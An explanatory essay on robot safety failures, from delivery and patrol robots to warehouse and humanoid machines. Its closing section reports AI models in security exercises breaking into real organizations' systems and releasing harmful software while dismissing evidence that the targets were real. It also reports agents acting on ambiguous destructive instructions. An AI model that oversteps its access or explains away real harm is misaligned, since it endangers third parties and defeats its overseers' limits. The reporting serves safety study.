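Knightscope's Stacy Dean Stephens told Inverse that the robot's wheel slip algorithm had failed to detect a skid on loose brick, "rendering the cliff identification system not suitable for that instance". The Independent reported that the algorithm missed the uneven surface, but Stephens's account is more specific and comes directly from the company. Knightscope sent a replacement within 48 hours and gave the complex a month's credit.

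Stephens did not explain how a skid could keep the robot from detecting a drop. The robot may have relied on a map showing where the steps were and lost track of its position. If a wheel slips during a turn and leaves the robot's estimated heading wrong by 3 degrees, the robot is half a meter off course after 10 meters.

Or the robot may have detected the edge and braked, but slid over it. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, which is a guess for loose brick, a robot moving at speed v slides for

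v² / (2 × 0.2 × 9.8) meters.

That is 5 centimeters at 1 mph and 46 centimeters at the K5's top speed of 3 mph. If the wheels lock, their encoders record no movement during the slide, so the software may calculate that the robot has stopped. Either way, the software assigned high confidence to a wrong estimate of the robot's motion. Software can catch such errors by comparing the wheel data with the inertial unit and the lidar, if the slip is large enough to detect.

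### Why drops and water are hard to detect

Obstacle sensors detect objects that stick up and reflect a signal. At the top of a staircase, a horizontal laser beam passes over the steps and measures open space, as it would in a plaza. To find the edge, the robot needs a downward-facing sensor that can detect the missing floor.

A downward-angled lidar detects drops poorly at a distance. If the lidar is one meter above flat ground and its beams are 2 degrees apart, neighboring beams land 19 centimeters apart at two meters but 1.1 meters apart at five, so the robot may not locate an edge precisely until it is close. A 15-centimeter step down makes the beam that crosses it 15 percent longer. At five meters, a robot that tilts back 1.5 degrees on uneven brick gets about the same reading from level ground.

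An obstacle detector can often treat a missing echo as free space, but a drop detector has to treat it as a possible hole. If it always does so, the robot will halt at puddles and dark paving.

Still water reflects a slanted laser beam away, much as glass does. Sometimes the reflected beam hits a wall, and the software places a false point below the ground. A camera may record the sky's reflection or the bottom of the pool. Ultrasound helps with glass, but a downward-facing ultrasonic sensor can register the water's surface as solid floor. In Washington, however, the robot reached the steps before the water, so detecting the drop would have been enough to keep it out.

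Robot vacuum cleaners detect drops with short-range sensors under their front edge. A patrol robot could do the same, but it would have to stop within the distance between the sensor and its wheels. If that distance were 20 centimeters, a K5 on the loose brick in the example would stop in time at 1 mph but not at 3 mph.

Marking the steps as a forbidden area on the map adds another safeguard, but loose brick can cause both safeguards to fail (a common-cause failure) by throwing off the robot's position estimate and making it slide farther. A row of heavy planters along the edge would work regardless of what the robot's software calculated.

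### An alert button in Huntington Park

In June 2019, the police in Huntington Park, California, began using a K5 marked "POLICE" in Salt Lake Park. When a fight broke out in the parking lot, Cogo Guebara pressed the robot's emergency alert button several times. Gizmodo's *Useless Police Robot Fails to Call For Help When Needed*, citing NBC News, reports that the robot asked her to step aside and continued along its route, occasionally telling people to keep the park clean. Someone else called 911. About 15 minutes later, a woman left on a stretcher with a bleeding head wound.

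The button's calls went to Knightscope. It was not yet connected to the police, who also could not watch the robot's live video. Gizmodo does not report whether anyone at Knightscope answered.

This failure had little to do with the robot's sensors, since a button press is about as clear a request as a robot can receive, and a better camera would not have changed where the call went. The robot also seems to have moved independently of the button, because it treated Guebara as an obstacle while she was asking for help. A button that does nothing can be worse than no button, because the person who pressed it may believe the police are coming and delay calling them.

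When someone presses a robot's emergency button, the robot should stop, open a voice line and tell the person whether anyone has answered. If nobody answers within about ten seconds, it should tell the person to call 911. The robot can give that instruction without a network connection. The city could have found the fault before the launch by pressing the button and checking whether a dispatcher's phone rang.

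About four months after the coverage, Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020) described the button as reaching police dispatchers immediately. The company may have connected it by then. The same post includes a police analysis describing the robot as "operating at full capacity" from June to December 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the misdirected calls. Invoices in MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates* also show that the city received a $1,066 credit for four days of downtime that June.

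The police compared those months with the same period in 2018, before the robot arrived. Entries for police activity in the park fell from 277 to 249, which the police presented as a 10 percent reduction in calls for service. But the entries include activity that officers started themselves, and citations fell from 120 to 38. If each citation was one entry, all other entries rose from 157 to 211. Requests that went to Knightscope may not appear in the police figures.

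Crime and incident reports fell from 48 to 26. If the reports were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2 percent of the time. But the analysis covers one park with no comparison site, so it can't show that the robot caused the drop.

The city was evidently satisfied. Huntington Park City Council's *Minutes* (2021) record a 5–0 vote to renew the contract for up to two years. In August 2024, a company release on Business Wire announced a sixth year and again cited the 46 percent drop in crime reports.

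### The thin record of 2025 and 2026

No K5 collision from 2025 or 2026 appears to have received comparable coverage. The robots may have improved, or collisions may have gone unreported. Incident databases can't show which, because they rely mostly on news reports.

Knightscope's securities filings add little about these incidents. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the first quarter, states that the company is not a party to any litigation it believes to be material. Knightscope lost $10.3 million that quarter, so a claim over a bruised foot would probably be too small to be material. *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges* (Bosch, 2026) reports that in November the company's executives answered analysts' questions about combining robots with human guards. A nearby guard who received the robot's alert could respond to someone pressing the alert button or check on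 a fallen child.

In the best-documented recent case, Dublin, Ohio, withdrew a police robot called DubBot in May 2026 because it had not met the city's operational needs, according to WHIO's *Ohio city discontinues police robot program after failing to meet operational needs* (2026). In nearly ten months, the robot identified no criminal incidents and contributed to no tickets or arrests, a city spokesperson said in Vugrincic's *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (2026). There may have been no incidents where the robot patrolled, or it may have missed them. The city would need a separate record of incidents in the same places to tell which.

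### What a research robot's logs recorded

A European research project published much more about its patrol robots. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports two deployments with the security company G4S, in which a wheeled robot patrolled offices, checked fire exits and looked for unusual movement.

| Security deployment | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Total running time | 21 days | 35 days, 3 hours |
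| Longest single run | 6 days, 19 hours | 28 days |
| Separate runs | 18 | 2 |
| Distance | 20.6 km | 44.3 km |
| Tasks completed | 963 | 4,631 |
| Share of time autonomous | 18% | 51% |

The last row shows the percentage of its permitted operating time, usually office hours, that the robot spent actively performing tasks. The rest could include charging as well as failures. Hawes and colleagues reported this figure alongside running time because a robot that does nothing can run for weeks. They attribute most of the 2014 failures to software that crashed or froze. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands.

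They also counted each attempt to recover from a navigation failure. They considered a recovery successful if no other failure occurred within one minute or one meter of travel. The figures below combine the 2015 security deployment with one in an Austrian care home.

| Failure | What the robot did | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | Asked people nearby to push it clear | 325 | 54% |
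| No usable path | Waited and retried, backed up, then asked for help | 1,700 | 42% |
| Stuck on carpet | Commanded higher motor speeds | 263 | 6% |

That is 2,288 attempts in 68 kilometers, or one every 30 meters, though several attempts could belong to the same problem. Fewer than two in five succeeded. Knightscope's 25,000 miles without a reported incident can't be compared with these figures, because a robot can stall and recover thousands of times without anyone calling it an incident.

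In the log, pushing harder almost never freed a robot from carpet, and successful recoveries in the office clustered near doors and desks. The robots used their travel records to favor routes they had got through before. Their response to contact was stricter than the one Knightscope described at Stanford. A pressed bumper cut power to the drive, and the robot could not move until someone pushed it clear. When a robot backed away after other kinds of failure, it pointed a depth camera in the direction it was moving.

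The project also tested how well its robot could predict people's movements. Using five weeks of data from the office, the robot tried to match each walk to a known pattern based on the first fifth of the walk. Its precision was 63 percent and its recall 48 percent. According to MuckRock, Huntington Park's police had told their city council that the K5 could "differentiate between a harmless passer-by and potential criminal". That is a much harder judgment, and the police gave no error rate for it.

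These logs record only failures that the robot detected. A robot that skidded toward a flight of steps without detecting the slip would not log a failure until it fell.

*Sobi* (2021) describes a later 16-day deployment of a service robot that patrolled one floor during office hours, and includes a table of its recovery attempts. The robot was patrolling, and not in an error or recovery state, for 69 percent of the working day. This figure is not directly comparable with the 51 percent from STRANDS, which counted time spent on a wider range of tasks.

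## Warehouse robots: injury records and floors built for stopping

Delivery and security companies largely decide which collisions to make public, but American employers must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) when a robot badly injures a worker. They have eight hours to report a death and 24 to report an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. These reports are part of an official record of robot injuries, though most of the robots in that record are fixed to the floor.

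### Three counts of injured workers

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 accidents involving robots from 2015 to 2022 in OSHA's Severe Injury Reports. Fixed robots, such as welding arms, were involved in 54 of the accidents, which caused 66 injuries, mostly amputated fingers and broken bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23, which caused 27 injuries, mostly broken bones in the legs and feet. These patterns fit how the machines move, since an arm can close on a reaching hand, while a vehicle hits people low down or runs over their feet.

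The federal reports leave out many injuries. An employer doesn't have to report a broken toe that a clinic treats the same day, and the database doesn't cover states such as Michigan that run their own safety programs.

Deaths are easier to count, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles a census of them from death certificates, news reports and government files. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched that census for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", read each match, and found 41 deaths, 34 involving fixed robots and 7 involving mobile ones. The true number is probably higher, because the census had no separate code for robots and the search omitted terms such as "autonomous mobile robot".

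The newest large count also includes milder injuries. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) confirmed 1,076 of 2,399 possible claims after three people reviewed each one. In 85 percent of the confirmed claims, the worker missed no more than a week of work.

| Record | Years | Fixed robots | Mobile robots | Unclear | Mobile share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
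| Severe injury reports | 2015–2022 | 54 | 23 | 0 | 30% |
| Deaths | 1992–2017 | 34 | 7 | 0 | 17% |
| Ohio claims | 2001–2020 | 937 | 64 | 75 | 6% |

The mobile share varies partly because the severe injury reports start in 2015, when mobile robots were spreading quickly. The Ohio claims also include many injuries in which no robot hit anyone. About a fifth involved overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts. Only four claims in 20 years came from transportation, warehousing and utilities combined. That is weak evidence that warehouses are safe, because most very large employers insure themselves and so don't appear in the data.

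None of these studies can show how dangerous a robot is per hour of work beside it, because nobody has published how many hours people spend near the robots. If 100,000 Americans had each spent 1,000 hours a year near mobile robots from 2015 to 2022, the 23 severe accidents would amount to one per 35 million hours. If a million people had done so, the rate would be one per 350 million. Even if the real number of hours were known, the rate would be uncertain because there were only 23 accidents.

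The same gap makes trends hard to interpret. Robot claims in Ohio fell by 51 percent over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped. But they couldn't calculate rates, because they lacked reliable employee counts for all employers. Ohio's factories also employed far fewer people in 2020 than in 2001, which would have reduced claims even if the robots were no safer.

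### Machines that start again during a repair

At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened while someone was maintaining the robot. The records describe the task in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. In one case, a laser-guided forklift reactivated and crushed a warehouse worker who was trying to remove debris from it. Suresh and colleagues describe a less serious accident in Ohio, in which an employee reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch and a wheel ran over the employee's hand.

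Cleaning a sensor may be especially dangerous. If a robot has stopped because debris blocks its scanner, wiping the scanner removes the reason for the stop, and the robot can start moving while the worker is still within reach. A protective stop is suitable for someone crossing the robot's path but not for someone with an arm under it, because the robot can resume by itself. For such work, Layne recommends shutting off power completely and locking it out. In practice, the worker padlocks the switch and keeps the key, so neither the software nor a colleague can restart the machine.

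### How a transport robot stops for a person

ISO 3691-4, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the main standard for robots that carry goods around warehouses. It covers driverless industrial trucks and lists autonomous mobile robots as an example, according to Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety*.

A typical mobile warehouse robot has a safety laser scanner that sweeps a flat plane near the floor. Engineers program an outer and an inner zone into the scanner. The robot slows down when something enters the outer zone. If the object reaches the inner zone, the scanner triggers a protective stop without waiting for the route planner. The stop doesn't depend on identifying the object, so mistaking a leg for a box can't prevent it.

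The inner zone has to be longer than the distance the robot needs to stop:

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) + margin.

At 2 meters per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, braking at 2 meters per second squared and a margin of 0.2 meters, the distance is

2 × 0.3 + 2² ÷ (2 × 2) + 0.2 = 1.8 meters.

At 1 meter per second, the required distance is only 0.75 meters, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. Scanners therefore usually store several sets of zones and switch between them as the robot speeds up, slows down or turns. When this robot slows gently from 2 to 1 meter per second, at 1 meter per second squared, it travels 0.6 meters before braking starts and 1.5 meters while braking. The outer zone must therefore reach at least 2.85 meters ahead to leave 0.75 meters once the robot has slowed.

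The calculation assumes a particular braking rate. If a heavy load or a wet floor halves that rate, the robot needs 2.8 meters to stop. With its zone still set to 1.8 meters, it would hit a person at the edge of the zone at about 1.3 meters per second. The formula also assumes the person is standing still. Even at the full braking rate, someone walking toward the robot at 1.6 meters per second covers 2.1 meters during the 1.3 seconds the robot takes to react and stop, so the zone would have to reach 3.9 meters for the robot to stop before they meet.

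ISO 3691-4 sets a reliability target of performance level d for the detection system, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year could still have up to five such failures a year. A failure injures someone only if a person is in the way before the fault is discovered.

The target covers equipment faults, such as a dead sensor or a stuck relay, but not objects that a working scanner can't detect, such as a tabletop above its beam. Safety scanners also have to detect very dark surfaces, which helps them detect people wearing black trousers.

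### Amazon's robot-only floors

Amazon avoids most of these encounters by keeping people away from the robots. In many of its warehouses, low, wheeled robots carry shelves across a fenced floor to workers at stations along the edge. The robots read codes on the floor to find their position, and central software plans their routes. The robots don't have to distinguish people from pallets, because people aren't normally on the floor.

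Staff still go onto the robots' floor to pick up dropped items or deal with a stalled robot. They used to mark their work area in the software so that the robots would route around it. In early 2019 Amazon described a wearable replacement, which it calls a vest but is more like a belt with suspenders. It sends a signal that robots can detect from farther away than they could detect a person. Nearby robots slow down, and the route planner directs the others around the area.

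This design removes the uncertainty of recognizing a crouching worker from a partial view, because the robot only has to receive a signal from a known device. The signal doesn't depend on the lighting or the worker's clothes. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* recommends similar equipment, a radio-based proximity warning, for people who operate newer kinds of robot.

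The vest system's weak point is that it can't detect a person without a working vest. If the software treats a missing signal as proof that nobody is there, it will overlook a worker whose vest battery is flat. This is the same mistake as recording a missing laser echo as free space. A safer system would open the gate only after receiving the vest's signal, and would stop the robots in the area if the signal disappeared before the wearer had left. The robots' own obstacle sensors are a useful backup because they don't rely on the vest.

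### Three colliding robots in Erith

The British online grocer Ocado packs its robots even more tightly. Its warehouse in Erith, in southeast London, had two grids, each the size of three football pitches, according to Ingenia's *Hives of activity*. More than 1,700 robots ran on rails across the top of each grid and lifted bins from stacks up to 21 deep. They passed less than 10 millimeters apart at 8 meters per second, which may be their combined speed.

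At that spacing, a robot can't wait until it detects a neighbor to brake. Central software plans all the movements and contacts each robot ten times a second, an approach Ocado Group still uses. Paul Clarke, Ocado's technology chief at the time, told Ingenia that robots dodging one another on their own could never have handled the required number of orders.

A robot may enter a square only after the software clears it, and it reports the square free when it leaves. Ingenia states that this prevents collisions even if a robot breaks down. The principle is sound, because a robot that goes silent never reports its square free, so the software keeps other robots out. A carelessly designed occupancy grid would treat a square with missing information as free and let them in.

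On July 16, 2021, three robots collided at Ocado's Erith warehouse and a fire started. London Fire Brigade's *Fire at commercial property* (2021) reports that about 800 staff left the building before crews arrived. The brigade sent 15 engines and around 100 firefighters, who took more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control. Nobody was hurt. Bateman (2021), in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*, reports that customers' orders were canceled.

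Ten days later, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributed the fire to the collision but didn't explain why the robots had collided. The brigade had listed the cause as under investigation and appears not to have made any later finding public.

At least one of the assumptions behind the grid must have failed. A robot might have reported a square as free before fully leaving it, or slid past its stopping point. A wheel might have come off its rail, leaving part of the robot in a neighboring square. The software might also have cleared two robots for the same space. In the first three cases, the software would have been wrong about which squares were free without registering any doubt, which is a confident error. Checking for silent robots would not have caught it, because the robots would still have been sending messages.

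Separate sensors on each robot could in theory detect a neighbor in the wrong place, but they would leave very little time to react. A robot moving at 4 meters per second and braking at 2 meters per second squared needs 4 meters to stop, even with no reaction time or margin, so a robot one square away is far too close to avoid. Ocado could slow the whole grid or space the robots farther apart, but either would reduce the number of orders it can process.

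Stopping would not have made the burning robots safe either, because a robot that halts on this grid stays above a stack of plastic bins, with other stacks on every side. The protection had to come from equipment that didn't depend on the traffic software. Ocado Group credited sprinklers, evacuation and fire controls, many of which it had added after a safety review in 2019. It put the damage at less than 1 percent of the grid. The grid is the size of three football pitches, so 1 percent is about 200 square meters, which is still a large fire.

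The review followed a worse fire at Ocado's warehouse in Andover in February 2019, which burned for four days. Investigators traced it to an electrical fault in a battery charger that ignited a robot's plastic lid, according to BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. Ocado then removed the lids and added heat sensors and more smoke detectors. The Erith site reopened within two days, which is some evidence that the changes helped, although the Erith fire started differently and the two buildings and fires differed in other ways.

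### A robot that falls when the power goes off

A wheeled warehouse robot on a level floor stays upright when its power is cut, and many have brakes that lock automatically. This makes an emergency stop simple, because the robot will come to rest even if its motors, battery and software all fail. A two-legged robot must constantly adjust its joints to keep its balance while it stands or walks, so it falls when it loses power.

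It falls quickly. Suppose a 70-kilogram robot has its center of mass 0.9 meters above the floor. If its joints stay rigid when the power goes off, it topples like an upside-down pendulum. The time scale of the fall is

√(0.9 / 9.8) ≈ 0.3 seconds,

and a lean of 2 degrees grows to 30 degrees in about one second. If the knees give way, the robot drops sooner. Either way, its center of mass might fall 0.8 meters and release

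70 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 550 joules,

about six times the kinetic energy of a 35-kilogram delivery robot at 5 mph. Someone who presses the emergency stop because the robot is too close may bring it down on themselves.

A better stop would have the robot take a last step, crouch or sit before switching off. Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot can do a version of this, sitting down before its motors lose power. But the robot needs working sensors, motors and balance software, as well as a charged battery, to do it. Any of these may have failed, so the same fault can cause the emergency and prevent this kind of stop. Keeping people at least the robot's height away or attaching the robot to an overhead line can reduce the risk, but both limit what it can do alongside people.

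Most existing standards don't deal with this problem. IEEE (2025), an engineers' association, concluded from a review of humanoid robots that most robot standards apply to machines that are fixed in place or stable when still. The trade article *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* points out that until a suitable standard exists, companies that use two-legged robots have to bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls.

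ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. By mid-2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, in which national standards bodies comment on the text. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year plan, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication is likely in 2028 at the earliest if it stays on schedule. Novanta sells robot components and takes part in the drafting.

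The new standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a shop or on a sidewalk. It will also leave out robots that a person steers the whole time. A second part, on how to install the robots it covers safely in a particular workplace, is to follow separately.

China is increasing its number of standards faster. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed developing at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, on subjects including testing, safety and ethics, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by* (2026). In October regulators approved six national standards, including one on how the robots perceive their surroundings, as Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports. Better perception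 may reduce emergency stops, but it doesn't settle what a robot should do when its balance system fails.

### How much of the advantage comes from the floor

Stopping is better engineered in warehouses than on sidewalks in at least one respect, because a warehouse robot that meets ISO 3691-4 has a detection system with a defined reliability target and a stopping distance that can be calculated from measurable quantities. Sidewalk companies say their robots yield and stop, but they haven't published comparable failure rates or stopping distances, so outsiders can't check whether their robots stop as reliably.

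Most of the advantage probably comes from the setting, though. At 5 mph, a delivery robot with the same scanner, zones, reaction time, braking rate and margin would need 2.1 meters to stop on level ground. Going down a 1-in-12 ramp, it would need 3 meters, because gravity would reduce its braking rate from 2 to about 1.2 meters per second squared. People on a busy sidewalk constantly walk closer than that, so the robot would spend much of its time standing still. The scanner would also react to snowflakes, tall grass and the rising ground at the foot of a ramp.

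A warehouse manager can tolerate robots that stop often because the stops mainly delay the company's own goods, while a stopped sidewalk robot can block the public. The manager can also level the floor, cover the glass, train the staff and close an aisle. A delivery robot moved into that building would no longer encounter bus shelters, traffic signals or railroad tracks, so many of its hardest problems would disappear without any change to its software.

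However, some sidewalk collisions could happen just as easily in a warehouse, such as when the Starship robot in Tempe reversed into a woman who had walked behind it. ISO 3691-4 calls for detection in the direction of travel across the full width of the truck, so a robot that backs up at normal speed needs to monitor the space behind it. If detecting someone in a rear zone had directly triggered a stop, the robot would not have needed to predict where the woman was going. Delivery companies could adopt that safeguard without a fenced floor, using a short zone at low speed so the robot could still move among people.

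## What the robot cases imply for software agents

A software agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools such as web browsers, code and online accounts. A program called a harness connects the model to its tools. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task ends. Like delivery robots, agents have to act on incomplete information, so the robot cases suggest where agents might go wrong, but confirming this requires evidence from agents themselves.

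### Exercises that reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Each model was doing a cybersecurity exercise against a fictional target. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but because of a configuration error it did. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

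In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software to the public while describing its surroundings as a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that they were real. Anthropic's researchers later showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model, which judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way after only about 1 percent of its actions.

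This resembles a confident error, but it has a different cause from the bus shelter crashes. Serve's sensors missed the glass, whereas the model received the evidence and explained it away. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model starts with a 1 percent chance that its surroundings are real, and that each independent clue is three times as likely in real surroundings as in a simulation. After five clues, the odds should be

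(1 / 99) × 3⁵ ≈ 2.5,

or a probability of about 71 percent. If the model instead takes each clue as a sign of how elaborate the simulation is, no number of clues will change its conclusion.

Mythos 5 also carried on when it did express doubt. The researchers replayed the incident from just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the system was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent of replays with or without them. In one exchange, it put the chance that the target was real at 5 percent. When asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent instead of stopping. Under the rule for choosing between going, stopping and asking, even a 1 percent chance is too high to proceed when the possible harm is a thousand times greater than the harm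 from pausing.

When told unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, the model dropped its original plan in every replay, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of the task's limits worked 90 percent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. Similarly, a robot's operator in Los Angeles took lifted police tape as permission to drive through. In replays, more evidence that the company was real did not change the model's behavior. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from about 69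 to 23 percent, and a direct instruction cut it to zero.

Two of the models had lost their assigned targets and had no working way to give up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but another configuration error had disabled the command. It tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outside system. An internal research model carried on after its target shut down on schedule. When the researchers replayed that run and told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it quit within four turns every time. As the Miami rail crossing also showed, a fallback has to work when the normal route fails, and someone has to test it beforehand.

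Anthropic first described the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). At the time, the company considered them closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now says it relied too heavily on those statements. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, also missed a fourth incident. A later search of 481 million found no other case as serious.

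Anthropic has published far more detail than any delivery company has about a collision, but it was analyzing its own product and relied heavily on AI models to grade the results. METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Those rates are hard to interpret because the runs really were simulations, so a model that identified them as simulations was correct.

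### How often agents ask

Agents in ordinary use sometimes stop to ask for clarification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4 percent of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1 percent, according to figures relayed by the software company Cosmic. It asked more than twice as often on those tasks as on the simplest ones, which is some evidence that it detects difficulty.

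The totals combine stops made for different reasons. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13 percent, and to get approval in 11 percent. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. In some of those cases, Claude probably should have asked first. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and usage data can't show how often it failed to ask a necessary question.

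Researchers can count those missing questions by deliberately leaving information out of instructions. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 69 kinds of routine maintenance on software systems, such as deleting old files. They wrote 2,208 instructions that varied in how clearly they named the action and its target, and in how much damage a mistake could do. They tested five combinations of model and harness, with no human approval step.

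The agents asked in 1.7 to 44.5 percent of runs, depending on the combination. When they acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than necessary 56 to 68 percent of the time. The paper's abstract gives the 56 to 68 percent figure as a share of all runs, but its results put that share at 27 to 46 percent. Among runs in which the agent acted, 68 percent were safe when the instruction named one target exactly, and 9 percent were safe when the target was most ambiguous.

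Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but the possible damage had almost no effect on how often they acted. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0 percent when it could spread to shared systems. In the terms used for robots, they responded somewhat to p, the chance of being wrong, and hardly at all to H, the harm.

Missing restrictions are harder for an agent to notice than missing goals. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 tasks in 20,160 runs, some with complete instructions and others with goals, background information or restrictions left vague or missing. With complete instructions, agents succeeded 76.5 percent of the time. When the instructions left out the restrictions, agents still finished 77.5 percent of tasks, but every finished run broke at least one restriction.

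That result is partly unfair to the agents, since nobody can reliably obey an unstated rule. But they could have asked what they were allowed to access, and the study's figures imply that they asked a question in only about 5 to 10 percent of those runs. An agent has a reason to ask when the goal is missing, because it doesn't know what to produce. If a restriction is missing, the instructions still look complete, so the agent can violate the restriction without noticing any uncertainty.

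The harness also affects whether an agent asks. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs with unclear instructions under one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent under the other three. Ji and colleagues found that one model asked in 31.8 percent of runs under its maker's own harness and in 10.5 percent under another. They suspect that the maker's harness gives the model a dedicated tool for asking. If so, developers could get useful questions more often without retraining the model.

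Agents also have to ask early enough for the answer to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a missing piece of information at different points in a task and measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. In one set of tasks, this success rate was 40 percent when agents never learned the goal. It rose to 78 percent when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only to 50 percent when they learned it three tenths of the way through. Learning it seven tenths of the way through gave no benefit.

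Supplying a missing input, such as which data source to use, helped until about halfway through the task, because agents could find some of these inputs by exploring. Late answers could do harm. Agents that learned the input 90 percent of the way through succeeded 25 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for agents that never learned it. Gulati and colleagues conclude that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but in their own coding tasks a late reminder of a restriction still helped.

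In a separate test of 300 sessions, one model asked questions in 52 percent of sessions, another in 23 percent and a third in none. The two that asked questions did so, on average, 43 and 50 percent of the way through a session, long after a question about the goal would have helped most.

### Conformal prediction: how unsure is unsure enough?

An agent that can ask for help still needs a threshold for when to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) proposes a way to set one for robots that plan with a language model. In the paper's example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. The language model lists possible next steps and rates how likely each is to be right. The software adds a "none of these" option.

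The ratings may be overconfident, so the robot can't simply act on the highest one. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers to set a cutoff. Suppose engineers collect 99 of these calibration cases and will accept a 10 percent error rate. For each case, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the rating the model gave the correct option. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

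(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option rated at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. It asks when the ratings are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, because two options remain, and acts when they are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, because only one remains.

The method works because a new case of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, counting its own. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of ranking in the first 90, in which case the robot has kept the correct option. This holds even if the model's ratings are poor, although poor ratings usually leave more options, so the robot asks more questions. In the experiments, the method needed 10 to 24 percent less human help than the alternatives.

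The remaining 10 percent can include confident errors, in which only a wrong option passes the cutoff and the robot acts on it without asking. A 10 percent error rate might be acceptable for choosing a bowl but not for deleting a database. A stricter target needs more calibration cases. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 needs at least 999, because the position is 0.999 × (N + 1), where N is the number of cases, and it can't be higher than N. With fewer cases, the method has to keep every option, so the robot asks every time.

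The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps in a task. If each of ten steps had an independent 90 percent chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks and score each task by the lowest rating among its correct steps.

All of this assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. If the robot moves to a kitchen with unfamiliar utensils, the correct option might fall below the cutoff in 30 percent of cases instead of 10. The method can't detect this increase in errors because it has no correct answers from the new kitchen to check against.

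In the Claude incidents, calibration could have reinforced the models' mistake of treating real systems as simulated. If engineers had calibrated the question "Is this system real?" only on properly isolated exercises, the correct answer would have been "no" every time. Anthropic suspects that training may have had a similar effect, because many of its training environments are simulations and its models may lean toward assuming a simulation when they are unsure.

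Later work has mostly tried to make robots ask fewer questions or to extend the guarantee. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the robot's language model so that fewer options pass the cutoff and the robot asks for help less often. Robust versions of the method allow for some change in the surroundings, but someone has to judge in advance how much. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies this approach to planning.

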